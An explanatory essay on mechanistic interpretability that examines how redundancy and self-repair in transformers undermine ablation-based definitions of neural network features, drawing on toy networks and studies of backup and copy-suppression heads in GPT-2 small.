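# Redundant and self-repairing computation as a problem for defining neural network features by ablation

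## Transformers, features and the effect of removing a part

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Much of the work consists of claims that some variable inside the network represents a property of the input or an intermediate step of the calculation. Researchers call such a variable a feature. To test whether the network uses a feature, they often ablate it, which means removing it while the network runs, and check whether the output changes.

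Ablation can make a variable look unimportant even when the network relies on it. Networks often compute the same thing in several places, and in large language models later layers can change their own output in a way that compensates for a missing part, so removing the variable may have little effect on performance. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, lists redundant pathways as one reason why it is often hard to show that a part is strictly necessary. Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and the problem has a lot to do with how a transformer adds together the outputs of its parts.

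### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes a token more probable as the next one. Adding the same constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually subtract the average logit before comparing runs.

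The computation starts from an embedding, a vector that represents the token and has a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in the largest. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads that run in parallel and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted mix of the information there, and adds the result at the current position. The MLP layer treats every position separately. It maps the vector onto a larger set of numbers, the neurons, typically four for each entry of the vector, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and maps the result back to the original size.

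Neither half overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that after layer $l$ the vector is

$$z^l = z^{l-1} + a^l + m^l,$$

where $a^l$ is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and $m^l$ the output of its MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At the end of the last layer it is simply the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP layer has added along the way.

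The residual stream does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. What one part adds stays in the stream unless a later part removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by adding the negative of what an earlier part had added. Removing a part can also have effects much later in the network, because every later head and MLP layer takes its input from the stream, so each may receive a different input and add something different.

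One more step turns the final sum into logits. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, in *The Hydra Effect*, who studied a language model with 7 billion parameters at Google DeepMind, write it as

$$\text{logits} = \frac{z^L}{\sigma(z^L)}\,G\,W_U, \qquad \sigma(z)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer and $d$ is the number of entries in the vector. The divisor $\sigma$ measures the size of the sum, $G$ is a learned rescaling of the entries, and $W_U$, the unembedding matrix, holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit is high when the normalized sum points along that token's direction. Doubling the whole sum would leave the logits unchanged. The effect of a contribution therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the sum, and a removal that shrinks the sum increases the effect of whatever remains.

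### Features and components

Heads, MLP layers and neurons are components, meaning parts of the architecture that an experimenter can change individually. A feature is a variable that represents a property of the input or a step of the calculation, and it need not correspond to any one component. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Models also seem to represent many concepts as directions in the vector space of the residual stream, and any number of heads and neurons can contribute to one direction.

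Most of the evidence on repair concerns components. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention and MLP layers, while Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads. At the end of their study, McGrath and colleagues listed whether repair also happens with features as an open question. Applying a result about a head to a feature requires a further argument about what that head contributes.

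Researchers do not agree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons and circuit nodes among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that people use the word both for something inside the model, such as a direction, and for the property in the world that it represents, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the inner item the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. The distinction is useful here because an ablation removes a vehicle, and the same content may have other vehicles elsewhere in the network.

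A variable is a feature by a correlational definition if its value correlates with the property. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the property from the network's internal values. A variable is a feature by a causal definition if changing it changes the output behaviour tied to the property. Barez and colleagues require both, and define a feature as a structure whose activation is predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it.

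Correlation and causal role can differ within a single model. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports tests on vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes accurately recovered the count from the positions that cover the objects, yet replacing the values at those positions no longer changed the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same kind of replacement flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count there. So a probe can pick up information that nothing later in the network uses, which is the main argument for the causal definition. But an intervention can show that a position influences the answer without showing whether the position carried the count or only passed on some intermediate signal.

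*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) grades claims about features on six levels. The weakest claim is that some decoder predicts the property from the internal values better than a stated baseline does. A much higher level, causal deployment, requires that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway. Ablation operates at this level. The same requirement has come up in the debate over whether language models have beliefs. Williams and colleagues recount that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued that a state carrying information does not qualify as a belief until someone shows that the system uses it, and that later experimenters added interventions to their studies of how models represent truth.

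A successful intervention identifies one variable with a causal role, but there may be others. Barez and colleagues give the example of a direction in the residual stream that steers a model towards or away from refusing a request. Finding this direction does not imply that the model represents refusal only there.

### Replacing an activation

An activation is any value that the network computes on the way from tokens to logits, such as the output of one head at one position. To intervene on it, an experimenter runs the network, overwrites the activation with another value, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The causal inference notation for this is $\text{do}(A=\tilde a)$, which means that the activation $A$ takes the value $\tilde a$ whatever its inputs were. McGrath and colleagues note that this is an unusual situation in causal research. The experimenter knows the whole causal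 structure down to the individual parameter, can read every value and can repeat the intervention at will, but the network has an enormous number of parts with no obvious meaning.

An ablation is an intervention that replaces a component's output with a value lacking the usual information. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a batch of inputs, which keeps what the component adds regardless of the input and removes what depends on the particular text. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different, usually unrelated text. Single resamples vary a good deal, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts. The choice of replacement value can change the result, sometimes including its sign.

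A variable is necessary for a behaviour if removing the variable makes the behaviour fail or weaken. It is sufficient if the behaviour appears when the experimenter supplies or keeps the variable while removing or changing the rest.

### Total, direct and indirect effect

The effect of an ablation depends on how the experimenter lets the rest of the network respond. Suppose a network has a head A in layer 1 and a head B in layer 2, and its prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", one of the factual prompts that McGrath and colleagues used. The correct continuation is "baseball". Ignoring normalization, let the logit for "baseball" be the sum of what A and B contribute. In the intact run, A contributes 2 and B contributes 1 (these numbers are invented). B takes A's output as part of its input, and it contributes only 0.4 when A's output is set to zero.

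| Run | A | B | Logit | Change from the intact run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| A removed, B free to respond | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −2.6 (total effect) |
| A removed, B frozen at its intact value | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 (direct effect) |
| A intact, B at the value it takes without A | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 (indirect effect) |

The total effect of removing A includes every change to the output, including changes that pass through later parts. The direct effect includes only the path straight from A to the output, so the experimenter freezes B to measure it. The indirect effect is the effect through B. In this example the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because the output is a plain sum, but they may not once the normalization is included.

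These figures match what one would expect. Removing A takes away its own contribution and also disrupts the input of whatever depends on A, so the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect. Suppose instead that B contributes 2.2 when A is missing. The direct effect is still −2, but the indirect effect is +1.2, so the total effect is only −0.8. An experimenter who measured only the total effect would think A was a minor part, although it supplied two thirds of the logit in the intact run. Rushing and Nanda call the gap between the total and the direct change, here 1.2, self-repair. If B rose to 3, the total effect would be zero and A would fail the test of necessity.

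In a real transformer the direct effect does not require a separate run with everything frozen. The final vector is a sum, and as long as the divisor $\sigma$ keeps its intact value, normalization and unembedding together form a linear map, which one can apply to each term of the sum separately. The logit then splits into one contribution per component, plus that of the embedding. If the experimenter replaces a component's output $a$ with $\tilde a$ and freezes everything else, all the other terms cancel, and the logit of token $i$ changes by

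$$\left[\frac{\tilde a - a}{\sigma(z^L)}\,G\,W_U\right]_i.$$

With everything else frozen, zero-ablating a component changes a token's logit by exactly minus the projection of the component's output onto that token's direction. A resample ablation usually has close to the same effect, because the output from an unrelated text seldom points towards the right token. Papers tend to report the projection itself, without the minus sign, as the component's direct effect, so removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by about 0.5 when everything else is frozen.

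The technique is called direct logit attribution. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the whole residual stream partway through the network. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses it alongside ablation on a transformer that fills in Sudoku grids. The projection showed that certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in the part of the grid they cover. Mean ablation gave matching results. Ablating the head that covers columns 4 to 6 changed the logit by 1.43 on the head's target and by −0.17 on a control.

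The projection covers only what a component adds at the position where the model makes its prediction. Anything the component adds at an earlier position can reach the output only through a later attention head, so it belongs to the indirect effect. The projection also holds the divisor fixed, but actually removing a component changes the size of the sum and therefore the weight of every other contribution.

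## The ablation criterion and the small networks that defeat it

The causal definition of a feature needs a test that an experimenter can run, and the usual test is ablation. In its strictest form, the outcome of the test becomes the definition. Choose a numerical measure $Y$ of the behaviour, such as the logit of the correct next token, along with a set of inputs $D$, a replacement value $\tilde v$ and a threshold $\tau$. A variable $V$ is then a feature for the behaviour if and only if

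$$\Big|\;\mathbb{E}_{x\in D}\big[\,Y(x\mid \text{do}(V=\tilde v)) - Y(x)\,\big]\Big| > \tau,$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the inputs. The criterion therefore relies on the total effect.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) traces the ablation criterion to earlier work on the importance of a model's input variables, in which researchers replace one input with a random variable that carries less information about the original value and then compare the model's performance. McGrath and colleagues wrote that a loss of performance after ablation "seems like a reasonable definition of importance", although their own results gave them reason to doubt it. The threshold is the least principled part of the criterion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that researchers often pick an arbitrary cutoff, which reduces graded measurements to a division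 between causes and non-causes.

Like the causal definition, the criterion appeals to researchers because correlational evidence is weak. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount how researchers once treated attention weights as explanations, assuming that a word with a high weight mattered to the prediction. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions, so the pattern alone does not establish what a model relies on. Ablation tests that reliance directly, requires no theory of what the variable represents, and works the same way for a neuron, a head or a direction in the residual stream.

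The criterion also matches a familiar account of causation. Mueller connects it to the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that one event causally depends on another if it happens when the other does and would not have happened otherwise. Lewis later held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. The "if and only if" in the criterion goes further, because it also rules out every variable whose removal changes nothing.

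### The argument against it

The objection is short:

1. The network uses the variable. On these inputs, the variable's value contributes to the output.
2. When an experimenter removes the variable, other parts make up for the loss.
3. The measured change in the output is therefore close to zero and below the threshold.
4. So, by the criterion, the variable is not a feature for the behaviour.

Because other parts of the network make up for the variable's removal, ablating it has no measured effect, so by definition it does not count as a feature. Anyone who wants to keep the criterion unchanged has to deny either that the network uses the variable or that other parts make up for its removal.

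The defender can deny that the network uses the variable by insisting that "use" just means dependence, so a network does not use a variable if its output would have been the same without it. This is consistent, but it has an awkward result when two variables supply the same thing. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by the dependence test neither rock broke it. Likewise, if a network has two copies of a variable, the test counts neither as a feature, although deleting both destroys the behaviour. The defender can answer that the feature is the pair. I think most people would find that reasonable, but it gives up the original criterion, which tests one variable at a time.

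A defender of the ablation criterion could deny that real networks fully compensate for ablation, an empirical claim with some support. McGrath and colleagues found that repair in their model was incomplete, so ablations still had some effect. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated a group of components in a large language model that has the same effect whether some or all of them are active. When several components contribute to one output, their effects usually add up, so each has a measurable effect. By setting a low enough threshold for effect size, a defender could hope to identify nearly all features and accept missing a few.

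Mueller replies that networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, in which case ablation's misses are not random and bias the resulting picture of the network. Mueller also argues that graded measurement does not remove the problem, because variables that all push a later value to the same level will still have small individual effects. McGrath and colleagues add that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation, which would make the misses especially serious.

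*Many Are My Names* (2026) also offers some evidence on individual features rather than whole layers or heads. It examines features extracted from a language model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that decomposes activations into many rarely active directions. In a preliminary, informal check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour that the researchers already knew it was tied to. They attribute this to the model attending to the same information at several tokens, each with its own features, so that it can derive the behaviour again from another position. However, knowing that a feature is tied to a behaviour requires some other test of its role.

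### Six small networks

Small networks make the argument easier to assess, because in them there is no doubt about what each part does. McGrath and colleagues used two such networks to explain their results. Both have an input $u$, a variable $x$ that copies it, and an output

$$y = x + f(x,u), \qquad x = u.$$

They asked which functions $f$ would make the total effect of setting $x$ to zero vanish. One answer is erasure, $f(x,u) = -x$. The later part subtracts whatever the earlier part added, so the output is zero with or without $x$. The other is self-repair:

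$$f(x,u)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x=u,\\ u & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here the later part adds nothing in the intact run. Once $x$ becomes zero it adds $u$, and the output stays at $u$.

The table compares these two networks with four others. Each network has a part $a$, which equals 1 in the intact run, and a part $b$. Removing a part means setting it to zero, and each entry is the change in $y$ from the intact run. A backup is a part that contributes little in the intact run and much more when another part is removed. A counterweight already opposes a signal in the intact run, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. A joint ablation removes several parts in the same run.

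| Network | Intact $y$ | Direct effect of removing $a$ | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle variable: $y=b$, with $b=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Two live copies: $y=\max(a,b)$, with $b=1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Full backup: $y=a+b$, with $b=0$, rising to 1 when $a=0$ | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Partial backup: $y=a+b$, with $b=0$, rising to 0.7 when $a=0$ | 1 | −1 | −0.3 | 0 | −1 |
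| Counterweight: $y=a+b$, with $b=-0.7a$ | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Complete erasure: $y=a+b$, with $b=-a$ | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

Removing $a$ alone changes nothing in four of the six networks: the idle variable, the two live copies, the full backup and the complete erasure. The criterion therefore puts a variable that nothing reads in the same class as one that supplies the entire output. Ablating $a$ also cannot distinguish the partial backup from the counterweight, since both lose 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, $a$ is not a feature in any network in the table.

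Measuring the direct effect as well helps with some of these. It is −1 for the full backup and 0 for the idle variable. But it is also 0 for the two live copies, because the output takes the larger of two numbers and the second copy is still 1. Freezing $b$ makes no difference because $b$ would not have changed anyway, so self-repair as Rushing and Nanda measure it is zero in that network. The two live copies are redundant, meaning that both supply the same thing at the same time and either one would be enough. A study of self-repair could miss them completely.

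Removing both parts distinguishes the partial backup from the counterweight. It lowers the output by 1 in the backup network, where $b$ was sustaining the output, and by only 0.3 in the counterweight network. The joint effect is −1 for both the idle variable and the two live copies, but removing $b$ alone tells them apart. The most informative quantity is the conditional importance of $a$ given $b$, which is the effect of removing $a$ when $b$ is already gone, or the last column minus the one before it. It is 0 for the idle variable and −1 for the other five.

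That includes complete erasure, where it is less clear that $a$ should be credited. The output is zero whatever the value of $a$, so $a$ doesn't affect it unless someone disables the eraser. But a middle layer might read $a$ before the later part cancels it, and $a$ could then be a feature for something other than $y$. McGrath and colleagues suggest that some late MLP layers perform this kind of erasure as memory management.

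The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose the experimenter replaces $a$ with its average over many inputs, say 0.5, instead of zero. McGrath and colleagues' self-repair function adds the full 1 whenever $x$ differs from $u$, so the output rises to 1.5. In the table's backup network, $b$ switches on only when $a$ is exactly 0, so the output falls to 0.5. Mean ablation therefore has effects of opposite sign in the two cases, although zero ablation gives the same result for both.

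### How a real network could contain them

A transformer adds its parts together, so a maximum may look artificial. Mueller describes a more ordinary way to get the same behaviour, in which two neurons feed a third that saturates. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the third neuron's value is the logistic function of $6a_1 + 6a_2 - 3$, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The value is 0.9999 with both inputs at 1, 0.953 with only one at 1, and 0.047 with neither. Removing either input lowers the value by less than 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. The two inputs can represent different things. In Mueller's hypothetical example, one neuron responds to geographical terms and another to political terms, and both raise a third that predicts country names.

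The line between a live copy and a backup also depends on which variable one examines. For any two numbers,

$$\max(a,c) = a + \text{ReLU}(c-a),$$

where ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a network holds two copies, $a = c = 1$, writes $a$ to the residual stream, and has one neuron that computes the second term. The neuron is silent in the intact run and rises to 1 when $a$ disappears, so it is a backup in the table's sense. Yet the variable $c$ behind it was present all along and is as much a live copy as $a$ is. An experimenter who works with neurons would report self-repair, and one who works with the variables $a$ and $c$ would report redundancy. Neither would be wrong.

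Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a similar construction to prove a more general point. Their network has a main path with value $q$, a backup with value $a_b$ and an idle part with value $a_n$, all equal to 1 in the intact run, and its logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,\big]\,w,$$

where $w$ is the direction in the logits that the behaviour depends on. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is. The backup and the idle part therefore have the same activation, the same zero effect when ablated and the same zero derivative. No score that uses only these facts about the intact run can rank one above the other, however clever the score is. With the main path gone, $q = 0$, ablating the backup removes $w$ and ablating the idle part still changes nothing.

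The bracket multiplies out to $q + a_b - q a_b$, in which the two variables are interchangeable, so ablating either one alone has no effect. Gong and colleagues call $q$ the primary path and $a_b$ a dormant backup, but these labels reflect which one the experimenter already knew about. The construction proves that such cases are possible, not that they are common, though researchers have found partial backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI.

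More copies make the search harder. With three live copies, removing any two has no effect. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger models have many more. Mueller considers an exhaustive search over combinations intractable and suggests a greedy search instead. A greedy search can find a backup after it has removed the primary part, but it has no starting point when there are two equal copies and removing either one alone has no effect.

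### Null results without redundancy

A near-zero ablation effect can occur without any of these mechanisms, because the experimenter may have removed the wrong thing or measured something that could not change. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) audited an existing implementation of head ablation on GPT-2 small and found both problems.

The implementation fault was that the code zeroed values at the wrong point in the attention layer. Each of the layer's 12 heads produces its own block of numbers. The layer places the blocks side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes all the heads before the result goes into the residual stream. Removing a head requires zeroing its block before the mixing. The code that Huang audited zeroed a block of the same size afterwards, which deletes an arbitrary mixture of all 12 heads.

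This can produce a measured effect of exactly zero. Suppose two heads each output 1, and the matrix writes their sum to the first channel and their difference to the second, giving (2, 0). Removing the second head before the mixing changes the result to (1, 1), but zeroing the second channel after the mixing leaves it at (2, 0). In Huang's comparison of all 144 heads, the faulty and correct effects had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. The same comparison on DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, gave a correlation of 0.001.

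The measurement problem was that accuracy could miss the effects of ablation. GPT-2 small answered none of 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its score. It scored 99.5% on a copying task, in which the model sees four words, then the first three again, and has to produce the fourth. Even a large loss of confidence may not change that score if the right word remains the most probable. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. From a starting value of −0.83, a drop of 0.41 takes the typical probability of the right word from about 44% to about 29%, which may well leave the answer unchanged.

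Huang's results also weaken the other half of the criterion, which counts any variable with a large enough effect as a feature for the behaviour. Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, and removing them also affected the addition task. Performance on the copying task fell more, but the difference from random heads was not statistically clear (p = 0.078), and a larger rerun gave weaker evidence of one (p = 0.274). Some of the effect may be general damage. Huang used only zero ablation, which puts the network in a state it never encountered in training, and did not check whether mean or resample ablation would identify the same heads.

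### Redundant, or located elsewhere

Even when an ablation is implemented correctly, a null result can mean either that the ablated parts have copies or that the information was never in them. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to tell which. The study examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists have used the attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov tested whether these attention scores predict which genes change when an experiment suppresses a given gene. The test used AUROC, the probability that a gene that changed gets a higher score than one that did not, so 0.5 is chance. The intact model scored 0.704.

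Kendiukhov then ranked the model's 324 heads by how well they recovered known regulatory relations, and ablated the best ones together. Removing the top 5 or the top 10 left the score at 0.704, and removing the top 50 gave 0.701, not a significant drop. Removing all 18 heads of layer 14, or the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 15, changed nothing. Kendiukhov presents this as evidence of "distributed redundancy", but elsewhere in the paper concludes that the tests rule out attention as the place where the model encodes regulation, and that future work should look at the MLP layers or the residual stream.

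Redundant heads carry information that other parts also supply, as with the live copies, whereas the heads are idle if the information is elsewhere. The null result from ablating 50 heads at once is evidence against copies confined to those 50, but 274 other heads remain. In a separate test, adding attention scores to simple statistics of each gene, such as its variance, did not improve predictions at all. This gives some support to the idea that the information is elsewhere, since the heads may have had no regulatory signal for other parts to back up. Kendiukhov also reports that removing 20 random heads hurt more than removing the "regulatory" ones, but I would not put much weight on this because removing 50 random heads had no significant effect.

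A third possible explanation is that the ablation runs took their score from attention in layer 13 alone, which has the same score as the intact model, 0.704. Nothing removed after that point could then change the score. This would explain why the nulls were exact for the heads of layer 14 and the MLP outputs of layers 13 to 15, while removing the MLP output of layer 8 did change the score. Kendiukhov checked that the interventions altered the model's internal states and its logits, but a score computed partway through the network would not be affected by changes made later on. The match between the two scores is not conclusive. Kendiukhov acknowledges having no decisive positive control, a case where the method is shown to recover a known regulatory structure, so the nulls could be due to the test rather than the model.

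Joint ablation would help only if redundancy is defined carefully. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports that when an earlier study removed 20 pairs of features, each from the same biological pathway, the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a median "redundancy ratio" of 0.74. The live copies and backups in the table show the opposite pattern, with separate effects that are small or zero and a joint effect larger than their sum. Two features that are steps in the same chain would be expected to have a joint effect smaller than the sum. For example, when $y = a \times b$ and both equal 1, removing either lowers $y$ by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. So the 20 pairs may overlap in what they do without either member being able to replace the other.

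## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 small

The small networks above were designed with backups. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across backups in GPT-2 small while working out how the model completes one kind of sentence. They removed the three attention heads that contributed most to the right answer, and the model's output favored that answer almost as strongly as before. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, call this the first known example of self-repair and explain part of it.

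### The task and its circuit

The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names so far, dropping any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains.

Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. Across 100,000 sentences the average was 3.56, so the right name was typically about 35 times as probable as the repeated one.

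*Interpretability in the Wild* computed its mean ablations by averaging each head's output over sentences with the same template but three different names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a drink to". These sentences keep the grammar but have no single right answer. Averaging over ordinary task sentences would have kept the information that one name is repeated.

To find the heads that write the answer, they used a method called path patching. They ran the model on a task sentence and replaced one head's output with its output on the matching three-name sentence. They let the replacement reach only the final vector and kept the other heads at their original values. This nearly measures the head's direct effect, but later MLP layers can still respond to the replacement.

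Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) stood out as supporting the answer. Wang and colleagues called them name movers. At the last position, their average attention weight on "Mary" was 0.59, and they copy what they attend to. When the researchers fed a name through each head's weights, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

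Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and speculated that they hedge the model's predictions, since a confident wrong answer produces a high loss in training.

Four earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"), direct the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". An attention head sets its weights by comparing a query, a vector computed at the current position, with a vector computed at each position it can attend to. The S-inhibition heads read from the second "John" and change the name movers' queries so that they attend less to the first "John". Their output carries two signals, one for which name was repeated and one for where it first occurred. Reversing the position signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal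 lowered it only to 1.77. Even earlier heads detect the repetition.

| Group | Heads | Role in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | link the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | mark the word after the first "John" |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | find that word from the second "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | turn the name movers away from "John" |
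| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | two in layer 9 (9.0 and 9.7), four in layer 10 (10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10) and two in layer 11 (11.2 and 11.9) | contribute more once the name movers are gone |

Researchers call such a set of components, together with the connections between them, a circuit. This one has 26 of the model's 144 heads.

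### Removing the name movers

Most groups contain several heads that do the same job, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They ablated all three known name movers at once, expecting the model to fail the task. The logit difference fell by only 5%, which would leave the right name about 29 times as probable as the wrong one.

Wang and colleagues then repeated path patching with the name movers ablated. The two negative name movers now opposed the answer less, and one of them, head 10.7, supported it. Several heads that had contributed slightly to the answer became the main contributors. Some of these were S-inhibition heads, which were already in the circuit. From the others, they kept the eight whose effect was above 2% and named them backup name movers. They describe the cutoff as arbitrary and report that the exact choice of heads made little difference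 to the circuit's behavior.

This selection used the size of a head's effect after the removal, which can be large even if the removal did not increase it. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and the earliest name movers are in layer 9, so removing the name movers cannot change the output of 9.0 or 9.7. Any change in the measured effect of those two heads must come from the later MLP layers or the final normalization. The other six backup heads are in layers 10 and 11, so removing 9.6 and 9.9 can change their input.

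In the intact model, the eight heads behaved differently. Four of them (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attended to "Mary" and copied it, much as the name movers do. Two (10.2 and 11.9) attended equally to both names and copied both, which adds little to the difference between the names' logits. Head 11.2 favoured the first "John" and copied it, and 9.7 attended to the second "John". The word "backup" therefore covers both heads that were already doing a little of what the name movers do and heads that have to change what they attend to before they can help. Wang and colleagues did not study these differences closely, and wrote that it was unclear why or how the compensation happens.

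Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had caused the backup heads to form. Dropout sets a random share of activations to zero at each training step, so a model does better in training if it can still answer when some of its parts are missing. They did not test this, and McDougall and colleagues later found a mechanism that also produces repair, in a weaker form, in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues thought training was unlikely to favour perfectly redundant parts, but that redundancy was more likely within a narrow task, because two heads with different jobs across all text could easily do the same thing on sentences about Mary and John.

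### Copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They found that it does the same thing throughout the dataset, not only in this task. When the model is about to predict a token that already occurs in the text, the head attends back to that token and lowers its logit, which they call copy suppression. For example, given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 suppresses this prediction, which leaves more probability for "war".

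Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. McDougall and colleagues calculated how the head would change the logits if it attended to each token in the vocabulary. For 84.7% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. They also calculated where the head would attend if the model were about to predict a given token. In 95.7% of cases, the strongest match was that same token.

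The researchers then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9% of its effect remained, as measured by KL divergence (how far an ablation shifts the model's output probabilities). Measured by the absolute change in the model's loss (its prediction error), only 45% remained. In a stricter version, the head's attention could depend only on how strongly the model was predicting each token. This version kept 25%, or 61% after the researchers fitted a correction for every token in the vocabulary. Copy suppression therefore seems to be the head's main function, but the simplest account of it leaves out much of what determines the head's attention.

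Copy suppression produces self-repair without any part taking over the lost work. In the intact model, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, respond by lowering the model's prediction of "Mary", though not by enough to change the answer. Without the name movers, the negative heads have less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues tested this by giving the negative heads the name movers' output from a three-name sentence. Their preference for attending to "Mary" over the first "John" nearly vanished, leaving a gap in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

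To measure how much of the repair this explains, they compared each later component's contribution to the logit difference in the intact run, $x_c$, with its contribution after the ablation, $y_c$. The share of component $c$ is

$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)},$$

where the sum runs over all components after the name movers. The two negative heads together accounted for 39%. It is not entirely clear what this is 39% of, because the paper's text describes an ablation of all three name movers, while the caption of the plot mentions only those in layer 9. The plot also labels 10.0, itself a name mover, among the later heads, which fits the caption better.

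### A head that starts to help and a head that stops opposing

The remaining later components, including the backup heads, account for the other 61%. An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of change combine.

| Part | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Negative name movers | −1.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Backup heads | 0.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 |
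| Everything else | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Here the later heads restore 2.5 of the 3.0 lost to the removal, and the negative heads account for 40% of that 2.5. But the backup and negative heads respond very differently. If nothing else changed, removing the backup heads as well would lower the logit difference to 1.0, because they now supply much of the answer, while removing the negative heads instead would raise it to 3.5.

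The difference between a backup head and a weakened negative head matters for deciding where the network represents the answer. A backup head reads "Mary" from the sentence and writes it to the output, so a second component carries the same content. A negative head is a counterweight in the sense used for the small networks, because it was suppressing "Mary" and now suppresses it less. Copy suppression alone could also explain why Wang and colleagues saw the contribution of head 10.7 change sign. Suppressing "Mary" less would bring the contribution no higher than zero, but the contribution is measured as a difference between two names, so it would become positive if the head suppressed "John" instead.

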